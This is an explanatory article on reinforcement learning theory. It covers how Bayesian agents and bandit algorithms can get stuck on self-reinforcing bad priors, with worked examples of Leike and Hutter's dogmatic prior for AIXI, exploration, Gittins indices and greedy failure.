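# Can reinforcement learners correct self-reinforcing bad priors? Updating, required exploration and random restarts

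## How a learning agent forms beliefs, and why it sees only what it tries

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how an agent, a program that makes decisions, can learn to act well through trial and error. The agent takes an action, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its later choices. It is not shown the correct action or what would have happened if it had acted differently. An agent that starts out convinced that an action is ruinous therefore has reason to avoid it, and as long as it does, it collects no evidence about that action.

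A self-reinforcing bad prior is a mistaken initial belief that leads an agent to avoid the observations that would correct it. The belief can be about any action the agent can take, including changing its own learning rule, the procedure by which it turns experience into beliefs or behaviour. Whether the agent can recover depends on how it forms beliefs and chooses actions, and theorists have a fairly precise model of both.

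### Actions, rewards and value

Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, sets out the model in a very general form. At each time step, the agent takes an action and then receives a percept, made up of an observation and a reward. The history is the list of all actions and percepts so far. In Leike's example of a robot, the actions are motor movements and data packets, the observations are camera and sensor readings, and the reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached a goal. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action, or the probability of each action, for every history. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each percept for every history and action.

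Much of the field works with Markov decision processes (MDPs), a simpler class of environments in which the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action, so the agent can ignore earlier history. A bandit, named after the slot machine, is an MDP with a single state. Each lever has a fixed distribution of payouts, and the agent only has to find out which lever pays best. Leike drops these simplifications and also allows for traps, which are low-reward situations that the agent can never leave.

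To compare policies the agent needs a single number for a whole future. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a discount function attaches a weight γₜ to the reward at step t, so that later rewards count for less and the total stays finite. The most common choice is geometric discounting, where the weight shrinks by a constant factor at each step. With a factor of 0.99, the next 459 steps carry 99% of all the weight that remains. The value of a policy is its expected discounted future reward, divided by the remaining weight:

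V = E[γₜrₜ + γₜ₊₁rₜ₊₁ + …] / (γₜ + γₜ₊₁ + …)

The division keeps values between 0 and 1 and makes them easy to interpret. A policy that receives a reward of 0.5 at every step from now on has value 0.5, whatever the discount function.

### Prior, posterior and the Bayesian agent

A learning agent does not know its environment, so planning alone is not enough. A Bayesian agent handles this uncertainty with a list of hypotheses, each a complete description of a possible environment. The prior is the weight the agent gives each hypothesis before seeing any data. After each percept, the agent multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis gave to the percept, then divides by the weighted average of these probabilities across all hypotheses. The results are the posterior weights.

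One wrong prediction reduces the weight of a deterministic hypothesis to zero, while an unlikely percept only lowers the weight of a hypothesis that allows for noise. A percept changes the ratio between two hypotheses' weights only if they give it different probabilities.

The weighted average of the hypotheses is called the Bayesian mixture. A policy's value under the mixture is the average of its values under the separate hypotheses, weighted by the posterior, and the Bayesian agent follows a policy with the highest such value. This value includes the benefit of learning, since a policy can try something and then choose later actions based on the result. Leike therefore warns against treating the Bayesian agent as a pure exploiter of what it already knows. It explores when exploring has the higher value under its mixture, but in broad classes of environments it does not explore completely.

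AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is a Bayesian agent whose hypotheses cover every computable environment. It gives each hypothesis a prior weight proportional to 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length of the shortest program that specifies the environment, so simpler environments start with more weight. No computer can run AIXI exactly, and it is used as a theoretical model of a learner with unlimited computing power. Program length depends on the programming language (formally, on a reference universal Turing machine), and some choices of language produce odd priors. One example is Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior, under which deviating from a given policy almost certainly brings reward 0 forever.

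### What experience corrects, and what it leaves alone

In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem about Bayesian observers who watch a random process without influencing it. Suppose that every event to which an observer initially gives probability zero also has probability zero under the true process. (Mathematicians call this absolute continuity of the true process with respect to the observer's beliefs.) Then, with probability 1, the observer's forecasts of the entire future come arbitrarily close to those of someone who knows the true process as data accumulate. Closeness here means a small total variation distance, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two forecasts give to any event.

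QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online lecture on Blackwell and Dubins's theorem, simulates a sceptic and an optimist who watch flips of the same coin. The sceptic initially puts the chance of heads at about 0.11 and the optimist at about 0.89, while the real chance is 0.65. Both forecasts of the next flip move toward the real chance, and the total variation distance between the two observers falls from 0.99 to 0.23 after 600 flips. The lecture warns that the theorem does not by itself cover this simulated path, because each observer spreads belief over a continuum of possible biases and so gives the exact value 0.65 probability zero. A different theorem explains the convergence.

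Agents act, and so do not simply watch a stream, but a small change of viewpoint turns their situation into the passive one. Fix the agent's policy and imagine an outsider who predicts the whole sequence of actions and percepts. For the outsider this is ordinary sequence prediction, and *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) derives the convergence of an agent's predictions from exactly this reduction. Leike's version goes as follows:

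1. The true environment is on the agent's list with some positive prior weight, say 0.1. The mixture then gives every history at least 0.1 times its true probability.
2. Nothing that can really happen therefore has probability zero under the mixture, which is the condition that Blackwell and Dubins need.
3. The mixture's forecasts of what will follow from the agent's own policy converge to the truth.
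4. Value is the expectation of a quantity between 0 and 1, so two estimates of a policy's value can differ by no more than the total variation distance between the forecasts behind them. The agent's estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the true value.

This is on-policy convergence. The result is strong because it holds for any prior weight above zero. If the weight is zero, the guarantee no longer holds, even for predictions about the agent's own behaviour. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, an introductory essay, gives the example of a learner who assumes independent flips of a biased coin but sees one head, then two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. At the end of each run, the learner gives a probability of about two thirds to the side that has just come up, which then doesn't appear at all in the next run, and it never settles on a good approximation.

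The theorem concerns only the limit, so it also gives no bound on how long convergence takes. More importantly, convergence holds for the policy that the agent follows, and step 3 has no counterpart for other policies. As Leike points out, another policy may have a higher true value than the agent's own while the agent estimates it to be lower. The agent then has no reason to adopt that policy, and may never find out how good it is without doing so. *Exploration Potential* (2016) likewise notes that on-policy convergence does not mean that the agent's model of the environment approaches the truth, and that the agent may never learn to predict the value of the best policy.

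The issue remains in more elaborate accounts of the agent. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) studies Bayesian agents that treat themselves as part of the universe they predict. Their beliefs also converge if the true universe has positive prior weight, but whether their policy becomes optimal is a separate question.

### A small example

An example with two hypotheses and two actions shows the difficulty. At every step, an agent can keep its current learning rule, which yields a reward of 0.5, or switch permanently to a new rule, which actually yields 0.8 at every step. The agent knows the old rule's reward but is unsure about the new one's. It gives weight w to the hypothesis that the new rule always yields 0, and weight 1 − w to the hypothesis that it always yields 0.8.

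For this agent the value of switching is

w × 0 + (1 − w) × 0.8 = 0.8(1 − w),

and the value of keeping the old rule for good is 0.5. Switching looks better only if 0.8(1 − w) is greater than 0.5, which means that w must be below 0.375. Waiting a while and switching later is no improvement, because the result is a weighted average of the two figures. Nor does the chance to learn add anything to the appeal of the switch: once the agent has switched it cannot go back, so it could do nothing with what it learned.

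Now let w be 0.9. Switching has an estimated value of 0.08, so the agent keeps its rule and receives 0.5. Both hypotheses gave that reward probability 1, so the new weight is 0.9 × 1 / 1 = 0.9. The same happens at every later step, so w never changes and the agent keeps forgoing 0.3 per step. If it had tried the new rule once, it would have received 0.8. That reward is impossible under the pessimistic hypothesis, and w would have dropped to 0.

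The agent has made no error of reasoning. It gave the true hypothesis a prior weight of 0.1, so the conditions for on-policy convergence hold. Its estimate of the value of its own policy is right from the first step, but its estimate of the value of switching is wrong by a factor of ten. Its caution is also hard to call foolish given what it knows. If its 0.9 probability that the new rule is a trap were well founded, nine out of ten agents in the same position would be right not to switch. Only someone who already knows the new rule's reward can tell that this prior is bad.

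### Exploration steps and the possible remedies

The same problem can arise without Bayes' rule. Q-learning, a standard algorithm for MDPs, keeps a table with one estimate for each pair of state and action. In the code in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), all estimates start at 0, and after each step the program updates only the entry for the action just taken. Suppose this program faces the example above and happens to keep its rule on the first step. The entry for keeping rises above 0 while the entry for switching stays at 0, so a program that always picks the highest entry will never switch.

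The textbook code avoids this with epsilon-greedy choice. With probability epsilon (0.1 by default), it picks an action at random from all those available; otherwise it picks the action with the highest estimate. The random pick can also land on the favourite, so with two actions the less favoured one comes up with probability 0.05 at each step. An agent that chose this way would switch after 20 steps on average, whether w was 0.9 or 0.99. Such a random pick is one kind of exploration step, an action the agent takes at random or for what it may learn, and not because the action currently looks best. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, points out that a constant epsilon has a drawback even in harmless settings, because the agent keeps trying every action at a fixed minimum rate long after it has learned which ones are poor. Letting epsilon fall towards 0 over time addresses that.

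In terms of the convergence result, exploration widens what counts as the agent's own behaviour. Leike notes that if the agent sometimes takes every action, then all actions are on-policy, and the agent learns the consequences of each. *Embedded Agency* (2019) observes, however, that a random trial shows what happens when an agent takes an action unpredictably, and that the same action may have different consequences as a settled habit. In its example, an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read the applicant's character, or even its source code. The interviewer would reject an applicant with a standing intention to steal, but might still hire one that would steal only as a rare random experiment.

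Three possible remedies for a self-reinforcing bad prior are updating alone, required exploration and random restarts. With updating alone, the agent acts on its posterior and waits for the data to correct it. An exploration requirement makes the agent try actions at some rate whatever it believes about them, and epsilon-greedy choice is the simplest case. A random restart resets the environment, the agent's parameters or its beliefs to a randomly drawn starting point. In the example, updating alone does not help an agent whose w is above 0.375. An exploration requirement leads it to the reward of 0.8, but would lead it just as surely to a permanent 0 if the pessimistic hypothesis were true. Restarting its beliefs makes it switch only if the new draw puts w below 0.375.

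## A prior that makes its own test look ruinous

The agent in the example above had only two hypotheses, but a learner with many more can make the same mistake. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that this is true even of AIXI, which considers all computable environments. For any computable policy, however poor, they constructed a "dogmatic prior" that gives every computable environment some probability and still makes AIXI follow that policy, as long as AIXI expects more than some tiny amount of reward from it.

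### Building the prior

The construction uses an ordinary universal mixture ξ (xi), which is the Bayesian mixture over the whole list; a computable policy π (pi), which the agent will end up following; and a small positive number ε (epsilon), which sets how firmly the agent sticks to π.

Leike and Hutter use a list of environments slightly wider than the computable ones. It contains every environment whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, and it allows those probabilities to add up to less than 1. (One can read the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies, but the proof doesn't depend on this reading.) The wider list is useful because it includes ξ itself, so other environments can copy ξ.

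The environment ν (nu) does this, with one change:

- As long as every action so far agrees with π, ν gives each percept the same probability as ξ does.
- From the first action that departs from π, ν pays reward 0 at every step, with certainty and forever.

A program that can approximate ξ and compute π can approximate ν too, so ν is also on the list. The dogmatic prior gives it most of the weight:

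ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

The two coefficients add up to less than 1, which the definition of a universal prior permits, and only their ratio matters. Every environment keeps at least ε/2 times its old weight, so no weight drops to zero, and ξ′ is a universal mixture by the same definition as ξ.

Now suppose that the agent has followed π so far and has seen some history h. Since ν and ξ give h the same probability, Bayes' rule yields

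posterior weight of ν = ½ν(h) / (½ν(h) + (ε/2)ξ(h)) = 1/(1 + ε).

The history cancels out, so the weight of ν does not change with the number of steps, and ξ has the remaining ε/(1 + ε).

If the agent continues with π at a given step, ν and ξ make the same predictions, so the value under ξ′ equals the value of π under ξ. If it deviates, its value is a weighted average of 0, with weight 1/(1 + ε), and the value under ξ, which is at most 1, with weight ε/(1 + ε). Deviating therefore has value at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. So whenever the value of π under ξ exceeds ε, the next action of π is the only optimal one (Leike and Hutter's Theorem 7).

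With ε = 0.01, the weight on ruin is 1/1.01, or 0.990, and the value of a deviation is at most 0.0099. In the earlier example, let π be the policy of keeping the current learning rule, which gives a reward of 0.5. Even if ξ correctly predicted a reward of 0.8 from the new rule, the agent would value the switch at 0.8 × 0.0099, or about 0.008, which is about a hundredth of its true value.

The agent can meanwhile learn a great deal. A second version of the proof, in Leike's 2016 thesis, shows this most clearly and does not need ξ to be on the list. Leike pairs each environment with a twin that behaves identically along π but gives reward 0 forever after any deviation, and he moves a share 1 − ε of the environment's weight to the twin. Different pairs can differ in what happens along π, so the agent can work out which pair describes its surroundings, but it can't tell an environment from its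 twin without deviating. An agent with this prior may therefore learn everything it encounters under π very well without its belief about deviations getting any weaker.

### The one way out by updating

The guarantee in Theorem 7 no longer holds once the agent expects a reward of at most ε from following π. The agent then has little to lose by deviating, and a small chance that ξ is accurate about the alternatives may make them worth trying. Updating can bring the agent to this point because on-policy convergence still holds, so the agent will learn if π yields almost no reward.

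In the example with ε = 0.01, the agent's estimate of the old rule's reward would have to fall from 0.5 to below 0.0099 before a switch could look attractive. If ξ predicted 0.8 from the new rule, the threshold would be about 0.008. Evidence that the old rule gives low rewards can therefore lead the agent to switch, but evidence that the new rule gives high rewards can't, because the agent would get it only after switching.

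A supervisor who controls the rewards might try to use this exit by withholding them. *versions of aixi can be arbitrarily stupid*, a discussion on the online forum LessWrong, describes an agent whose dogma is to output "I am stupid" and nothing else. The participant who proposed this example thought the agent would eventually try something else if it kept receiving 0 reward. But if ε is small enough, the supervisor may be unable to punish the agent consistently, because an occasional stray reward, perhaps caused by a cosmic ray, could keep its expectations above ε. The theorem allows any ε above zero, and the smaller it is, the lower the agent's expectations must fall before it reconsiders.

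### Imitating any computable policy

A corollary of the theorem (Corollary 8 in the paper) turns this stubbornness into imitation. For any computable policy π and any margin, there is a universal prior under which AIXI's value differs from that of π by less than the margin, in every environment, computable or not. The proof has a simple idea behind it:

1. Discounting makes the distant future almost worthless, so there is some number of steps k after which the remaining rewards carry less weight than the margin. In the earlier example of geometric discounting, k is 459 for a margin of 0.01.
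2. The agent has finitely many possible actions and percepts, so only finitely many histories are k steps long or shorter. In each of them, ξ gives π a value above zero.
3. Choose ε below the smallest of these values. The agent then has no reason to leave π in any history of up to k steps.
4. Whatever the agent does later, its value can differ from that of π only by the small weight that remains.

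The ε in step 3 must be smaller than the value of π in every history, so it may have to be extremely small. For an agent with a finite lifetime, step 4 is unnecessary, and for every policy there is a universal prior under which that policy is the only optimal one.

These results also affect how intelligence can be measured. Legg–Hutter intelligence, which Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007, scores a policy by its value in a universal mixture. AIXI gets the highest possible score if the measure uses AIXI's own prior. But if the measure uses an ordinary prior, an AIXI with a suitable dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. There is also a universal prior under which doing nothing scores almost as high as any policy can. Consistent with this, *From AGI to ASI* (2026) says that no agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI when averaged over all computable environments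 with the universal prior, but that AIXI does not earn the most in each environment. The same is true of a dogmatic AIXI if the average uses its own prior. Leike and Hutter concluded that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, because what counts as optimal depends on the prior.

Leike and Hutter's examples of stuck agents come from very simple tasks. In a bandit problem, a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI pulling any lever with a nonzero expected payout. For example, if π always pulls a lever that pays 0.1 when the one beside it pays 0.9, an ε of 0.01 is enough to keep the agent following π. In an MDP, the agent can stay in any loop of states that yields some reward. In a sequence prediction task that pays 1 for every correct bit and 0 for every wrong one, an agent that is dogmatic about a policy that predicts only every third bit correctly earns 1/3 on average, while random guessing would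 earn 1/2. They note that AIXI succeeds at sequence prediction if it cares only about the very next reward, because threats of later punishment don't affect it.

None of these tasks contains a trap. In the bandit, the agent could try the other lever and come back without lasting loss, but its hypotheses include environments where it could not, and it gives those nearly all the weight. Restricting the hypotheses enough does remove the problem. Leike mentions the class of ergodic MDPs, in which the agent can always get back to where it was. If the agent considers only such environments, and looks further and further ahead as time passes, the Bayesian policy approaches the best attainable value whatever the prior weights. This restriction rules out an environment like ν, whose permanent punishment makes it non-ergodic. A designer who uses this solution therefore has to know in advance that no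 mistake is permanent.

### Why positive weight is enough for prediction but not for action

Bayesians often treat positive weight on the truth as the main safeguard against a bad prior, and for pure prediction that is largely justified. Solomonoff induction, the passive counterpart of AIXI, uses the same kind of prior but only predicts the next symbol of a sequence. In *Solomonoff induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) derives a bound on how much a bad prior can increase such a predictor's errors, measured by log loss. A predictor that gave probability p to the symbol that came next loses −log₂ p bits, so a guess at even odds loses 1 bit. On any sequence, the total loss of a mixture exceeds that of any one predictor in it by at most −log₂ w, where w is that predictor's initial weight.

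Suppose a mixture gives a good predictor a weight of only 1/101, the weight that the dogmatic prior leaves to ξ when ε is 0.01. Over the whole infinite future, the mixture loses at most log₂ 101, or about 6.7 bits, more than the good predictor. The symbols arrive whatever the mixture predicts, and the favoured hypothesis loses relative weight each time it does worse than the good one. The agent in the example can start with the same weight of 1/101 on the truth, but it forgoes 0.3 in reward at every step for as long as it runs.

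A similar bound holds for the choice of reference machine, the universal Turing machine whose program lengths determine the prior. Any universal machine can run the programs of any other with a compiler, a fixed piece of extra code. Changing the machine therefore changes the length of the shortest program for a sequence and the number of wrong predictions, each by at most a constant. Much of the field relies on results of this kind, called invariance theorems. *Realism about the external world* (2026) describes the usual practice of proving only theorems that hold for every universal machine and treating the choice among machines as largely insignificant. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) extends this robustness to trained predictors that approximate the ideal one. Changing the machine preserves the form of their average-case guarantee and adds constants that depend only on the two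 machines, not on the environment or the length of the sequence.

Leike and Hutter showed that there can be no invariance theorem for AIXI. Two universal mixtures differ by at most a constant factor in the probability they give to any history, and a predictor can overcome that factor as data come in. But an agent uses the same probabilities to rank its actions, and a factor of 100 can easily reverse the ranking of two actions. The reversed ranking determines which data the agent sees, so the factor may never shrink.

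In passive prediction, Young (2026) points out in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, the error bounds are finite, but a sufficiently poor choice of machine can make them arbitrarily large. Sterkenburg adds that for any given sequence, one can find two machines that give it complexities differing by any amount. A predictor with a terrible prior could therefore be wrong for a very long time, but its total loss is still bounded, while an agent's loss of reward is not.

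### The objection that such priors are artificial

Leike and Hutter wrote ν into the prior by hand and gave it nearly all the weight. One participant in the LessWrong discussion objected that this made the probability of hell unnaturally high. Another suggested that an ordinary programming language such as C++, with nothing odd added, ought to avoid the problem. He wrote that others shared this instinct, "but that's not a proof".

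If a dogmatic prior needed a very complicated reference machine, a preference for simple machines would exclude it, and the objection would be easy to make precise. Leike and Hutter measured how complicated the machine has to be by the length of the compiler, which is the number of extra bits one machine needs to run the other's programs. The table gives upper bounds on this length for the dogmatic prior and two other bad priors. K is the length of the shortest description on the ordinary machine U.

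| Prior | Effect on the agent | Extra bits to run the bad machine on U | Extra bits to run U on the bad machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogmatic | Follows π while π seems to pay more than ε | K(U) + K(π) + K(ε) + a constant | −log₂ ε, rounded up |
| Indifference | Finds all policies equally good over a lifetime of m steps | K(U) + K(m) + a constant | m |
| Gödel | Takes no action | K(U) + K(Peano arithmetic) + a constant | 0 |

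For the dogmatic prior, these numbers can be small. A policy such as "always take the first action" and the number 0.01 both have very short descriptions. In the other direction, the dogmatic machine needs only 7 extra bits to run everything that U can run. A fairly simple machine is therefore enough to make an agent stick to a simple policy, though an elaborate policy would require a more complex one.

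The indifference prior is easier to dismiss. Its machine combines the agent's first m actions with random bits, so the actions don't affect what the agent expects to see, and all policies have the same expected value. This machine has no programs of m bits or fewer, and a longer lifetime requires a new machine. Leike and Hutter called it unnatural for these reasons. Leike's thesis adds the Gödel prior, which targets AIXItl, a computable approximation of AIXI that acts on a policy only after proving a lower bound on its value. The prior prevents these proofs, so AIXItl does nothing. Since the Gödel machine needs no extra bits to run U, a rule that requires only a short compiler in that direction would allow it.

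Leike and Hutter considered requiring short compilers in both directions, but found that this only moves the problem to the choice of a reference machine, because "short" is relative to that machine. Someone who started from a dogmatic machine could apply the same rule and approve of machines close to it.

If ν is short to write down on an ordinary machine, then an ordinary universal prior gives it some weight, as it does the corresponding environment for every other computable policy. The same prior also gives weight to environments that reward deviation forever. Theorem 7 proves that on some machines the weight on ν overwhelms the weight on those environments. It doesn't estimate how common such machines are, or how the weights compare on a machine that nobody has tampered with. The objection is fair to that extent, because the theorem is no evidence that an agent with an ordinary prior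 would be dogmatic.

However, knowing that someone built this prior on purpose only helps a designer avoid this particular construction. A machine chosen for other reasons might still favour some untried policy in a less obvious way. To rule out every prior with this effect, the designer would need a test based on a property that one can check without knowing who made the prior or why. Calling the dogmatic machine unnatural states the result the test should give, without identifying such a property.

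### The search for a criterion

The best-known attempt to identify natural machines before Leike and Hutter's paper was Markus Müller's 2010 proposal. It starts from the probability that one universal machine simulates another, which depends on the length of the compiler. If a process that moves between machines with these probabilities settled into a stable distribution, the machines could be ranked by how often the process visits them, but Müller found that no stable distribution exists. Leike's 2016 thesis reports no better candidate.

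*Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (Alexander and Hutter, 2021) extends Legg–Hutter intelligence to environments that can punish as well as reward. It shows that some machines make the measure symmetric about zero, so an agent that ignores its rewards scores exactly 0, and it proposes using such symmetries to narrow the choice of machine. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) also treats symmetry as a candidate constraint, but describes intrinsically desirable properties of machines as elusive.

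Requiring symmetry between reward and punishment would probably weaken a dogmatic prior but not rule it out. Suppose every environment has the same weight as its mirror image, in which rewards and punishments are swapped. An environment that permanently punishes leaving π then has the same weight as one that permanently rewards it. For a policy such as always taking the same action, the two can cancel, so the agent expects leaving to be about as good as an average future. This deters leaving much less than the original prior did, but an agent whose policy does better than average would still stay with it.

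Averaging over all machines only replaces the choice of a machine with the choice of weights for the machines, since Young proved that mixtures of universal mixtures form exactly the same class as universal mixtures. A participant in the LessWrong discussion proposed such a prior over priors and expected that a little evidence would then be enough to favour a good one. But a dogmatic prior and an ordinary one predict the same percepts for an agent that follows π, so evidence doesn't settle the choice either. As a partial answer, Young concludes from his theorem that if some subclass of machines is especially suitable for induction, it can't be one that permits arbitrary weights, but he doesn't identify such a subclass.

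Some researchers instead blame the framework. *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (2023) uses Leike and Hutter's result to argue that any claim about the performance of software alone is subjective, because performance also depends on whatever interprets the software. It proposes a different formulation of intelligent behaviour. *Is Complexity an Illusion?* (2024) replaces the preference for simple policies with one for "weak" policies, and cites a proof that maximising weakness is necessary and sufficient for learning from as few examples as possible. Both give up the search for a natural machine, so neither provides a criterion for choosing AIXI's prior.

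The question was still open in 2026. Sterkenburg writes that the field widely regards the choice of machine as one of the main challenges for Solomonoff's theory. Recent authors who propose a remedy for AIXI tend not to change the prior. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, for example, cites the dogmatic prior as a notable case in which AIXI fails to converge to optimal behaviour, and recommends adding an exploration component to the agent.

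## How learning stops even when no option is ruinous

The dogmatic prior makes the agent expect permanent ruin, and in the small example with two learning rules the switch was permanent too. A belief can get stuck without either feature. Suppose the agent can return to its old rule whenever it likes. The old rule still gives a reward of 0.5, and the new one gives either 0 (with weight w) or 0.8. A single step under the new rule now shows which reward it gives, and if that reward is 0, the agent has lost 0.5 once and goes back.

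### What a reversible test is worth

With geometric discounting by a factor g, the value of trying the new rule is

w × 0.5g + (1 − w) × 0.8.

If the pessimistic hypothesis is true, the agent gets 0 for one step and 0.5 from then on, which has value 0.5g. If it is false, the agent stays with the new rule and gets 0.8. Trying beats keeping the old rule if

w < 0.3 / (0.8 − 0.5g).

An agent that cares only about the next reward has g = 0 and a threshold of 0.375, the same as for the permanent switch. The threshold rises to 0.857 at g = 0.9 and to 0.984 at g = 0.99.

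A failed test loses 0.5 once, while a successful one gains 0.3 at every step, or 0.3/(1 − g) in total after discounting. The agent therefore tests the new rule as long as the odds in favour of the pessimistic hypothesis are below 0.6/(1 − g). That is 6 to 1 at g = 0.9, 60 to 1 at g = 0.99 and 600 to 1 at g = 0.999. The threshold rises with patience because a more patient agent has more to gain from a good rule but no more to lose from a bad one. In the permanent version, patience increased both the gain and the loss, so it made no difference.

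The agent from the earlier example, with w = 0.9, has odds of 9 to 1. It tests the new rule if g is 0.99 but not if g is 0.9, where a test is worth 0.485 and the old rule 0.5. The difference is small, but w stays at 0.9 while the agent follows the old rule, so it never tests the new one. For any g below 1, some w below 1 is high enough to prevent testing in this way. This is why the guarantee for environments where the agent can always get back to where it was also requires the agent to look further and further ahead as time passes.

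### How bad luck can end the search

In bandit theory, a standard measure of the value of an option the agent knows little about is the Gittins index, which the statistician John Gittins developed in the 1970s. It is the sure reward per step that would make an agent indifferent between taking that reward forever and trying the uncertain arm with the right to stop at any time. For the new rule, the index is 0.8(1 − w)/(1 − wg). With w = 0.9, the expected reward on the next step is only 0.08, but the index is 0.42 at g = 0.9 and 0.73 at g = 0.99. If the arms are independent and the agent discounts geometrically, its best policy is to always choose the arm with the highest index.

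An agent that follows this optimal policy can still end up on the wrong arm, even without a pessimistic prior. Suppose the new rule pays 1 or 0 at each step, and the chance of a 1 is 0.8 if the rule is good and 0.2 if it is bad. The agent starts with even odds. Each 0 multiplies the odds that the rule is bad by 4, and each 1 divides them by 4. At g = 0.9, another try is worthwhile as long as these odds are below about 5.3 to 1. The agent therefore continues at 4 to 1 but stops at 16 to 1, which it reaches as soon as it has seen two more 0s than 1s.

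A bad rule is certain to reach that point eventually, and a good rule reaches it with probability (0.2/0.8)², or 1/16. When a good rule does, the agent goes back to the old rule for good, with a weight of 16/17 on a false hypothesis. Chance has then turned a neutral prior into a self-reinforcing bad belief. The agent's confidence is still well founded, since one in 17 of the agents that give up has given up a good rule. At g = 0.99 the limit is about 46 to 1, so the agent waits for a surplus of three 0s, and the probability of giving up a good rule falls to 1/64.

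Economists call this incomplete learning. Michael Rothschild described it in 1974 for a shop that chooses between two prices without knowing how likely customers are to buy at each. If the shop discounts future profits and experiments optimally, it eventually settles on one price, and with positive probability that price is the less profitable one. In 2000 Monica Brezzi and Tze Leung Lai showed that, in discounted bandits generally, an optimal agent can settle on an inferior arm with positive probability. Patience reduces the risk, as it does in the example. Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack note in *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning* (2021) that if the truth is among the agent's hypotheses, the probability of settling on a wrong action goes to 0 as the discount factor approaches 1.

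### An agent that explores and then stops

The agents above could learn what they needed from one arm's past rewards. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* gives an example in which an arm may improve over time, so a test that fails today might succeed later. Action 0 always gives a reward of 0.5. Action 1 either gives 0 forever or gives 0 before some unknown step i and 1 from step i onwards. The agent assigns weight 1/2 to the case where action 1 gives 0 forever, and weight 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)) to each starting step i = 0, 1, 2 and so on. Its discount factor is 0.9.

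At step 0, the probability that action 1 already pays 1 is 1/4. Trying it once, and staying with it if it works, has value

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875,

compared with 0.5 for never trying it. A Bayesian agent with this prior therefore has to explore early in its life.

Now suppose that the agent tries action 1 at step 100 and gets 0. That rules out every starting step up to 100. The later ones had a combined prior weight of only 1/204, so after the update the weight on "forever" is 102/103. However long the agent then waits, another test is worth at most

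(102/103) × 0.45 + (1/103) × 1 ≈ 0.455,

because it costs a step's reward if action 1 never pays and can bring at most 1 otherwise. The agent is better off with 0.5 and never tries again. If action 1 began to pay at step 200, the agent would miss twice its current reward for the rest of its life.

The conclusion depends on the failed test as well as the date. An agent that had not tried action 1 since step 0 would have more reason to try it again at step 100, because many possible starting dates would have passed. A failure well before step 100 is also enough to end testing. After a failure at step n, the combined weight on all later starting dates is 1/(n + 3), and the same bound rules out any further test if the agent fails at step 9 or later. The agent gave the truth positive weight from the start and explored when that was worthwhile, and what it learned gave it good reason to stop.

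### Agents that only exploit

A greedy algorithm is simpler than any of these agents. It always picks the arm with the best average so far, regardless of what it could learn from the others. In the textbook example of its failure, each of two arms is sampled once at the start. If the better arm happens to return 0 and the other returns 1, the algorithm never tries the better arm again. The chance that all the initial samples of a good arm are 0 shrinks exponentially with their number, so more initial data might be expected to make such failures negligible.

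*Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) proves that failures are much more common than that. Its model is based on online reviews, where customers arrive one after another, see all earlier ratings and pick the product that looks best. Since every customer has the same information, the crowd behaves like a single greedy algorithm. The model has two arms with rewards of 0 or 1, N initial samples of each arm, and a gap Δ between their average rewards. The proof mainly assumes that both averages are at least a fixed distance c from 0 and 1, and it requires N to be at least 1/c. If Δ is smaller than roughly 1/√N, the probability that nobody ever chooses the better arm is at least a constant times 1/√N. With a hundred times as much initial data, this lower bound falls only by a factor of ten. For larger gaps, it shrinks by a further factor that is exponential in NΔ².

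The proof combines two pieces of bad luck:

1. The better arm's initial average comes out a little below the other arm's true average. When the gap is small, ordinary sampling error makes this fairly likely.
2. The worse arm's running average never falls below that level. The chance of this is proportional to the margin between the two, which is about 1/√N.

If both happen, the better arm's recorded average stays at its low initial value. The lost reward then grows in proportion to the number of steps, whereas with good bandit algorithms it grows only logarithmically. Banihashem and colleagues do not give the constants in these bounds, so the theorem shows how the risk scales but not how large it is in a given case.

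Caution doesn't help, because the same lower bound on the failure probability applies when the customers judge each product by the lower end of a confidence interval. This holds for any degree of pessimism, even if it varies from customer to customer, provided N is large enough for the most pessimistic of them. A fixed amount of optimism reduces the bound but still leaves a constant probability of failure.

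Another of their theorems covers greedy agents with Bayesian beliefs and needs neither initial samples nor hidden constants. Suppose that nature draws the two average rewards from the agents' own prior, so that their beliefs are correct in that sense, and that arm 1 has the higher expected reward by an amount D. Then the probability that the agents never try arm 2 is at least D. If they expect 0.6 from arm 1 and 0.5 from arm 2, this probability is at least 10%. The expected advantage of arm 1 starts at D, and a Bayesian cannot expect it to rise or fall on average. The agents try arm 2 only once the advantage has fallen to 0 or below, and it can never exceed 1. For its average to remain at D, it must stay above 0 in at least a fraction D of cases.

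Some of those cases do no harm, because arm 2 is worse. But if the prior spreads some probability over every combination of rewards, arm 2 will sometimes be much better, and the agents' expected loss grows linearly with time. The theorem also holds when the agents can draw conclusions about one arm from the other, so a connection between the arms doesn't by itself prevent the failure.

For problems with finitely many arms and hypotheses, *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) shows exactly when the connections between arms are enough to keep a greedy algorithm from getting stuck. The condition depends on decoys. A decoy is a false hypothesis that correctly predicts the reward of the arm it ranks highest, even though another arm is actually better. If the hypotheses include a decoy, a greedy algorithm that starts with one noisy sample per arm has a positive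 probability of getting stuck on the decoy's top-ranked arm forever. If there is no decoy, the algorithm's loss grows only logarithmically, whatever its initial data.

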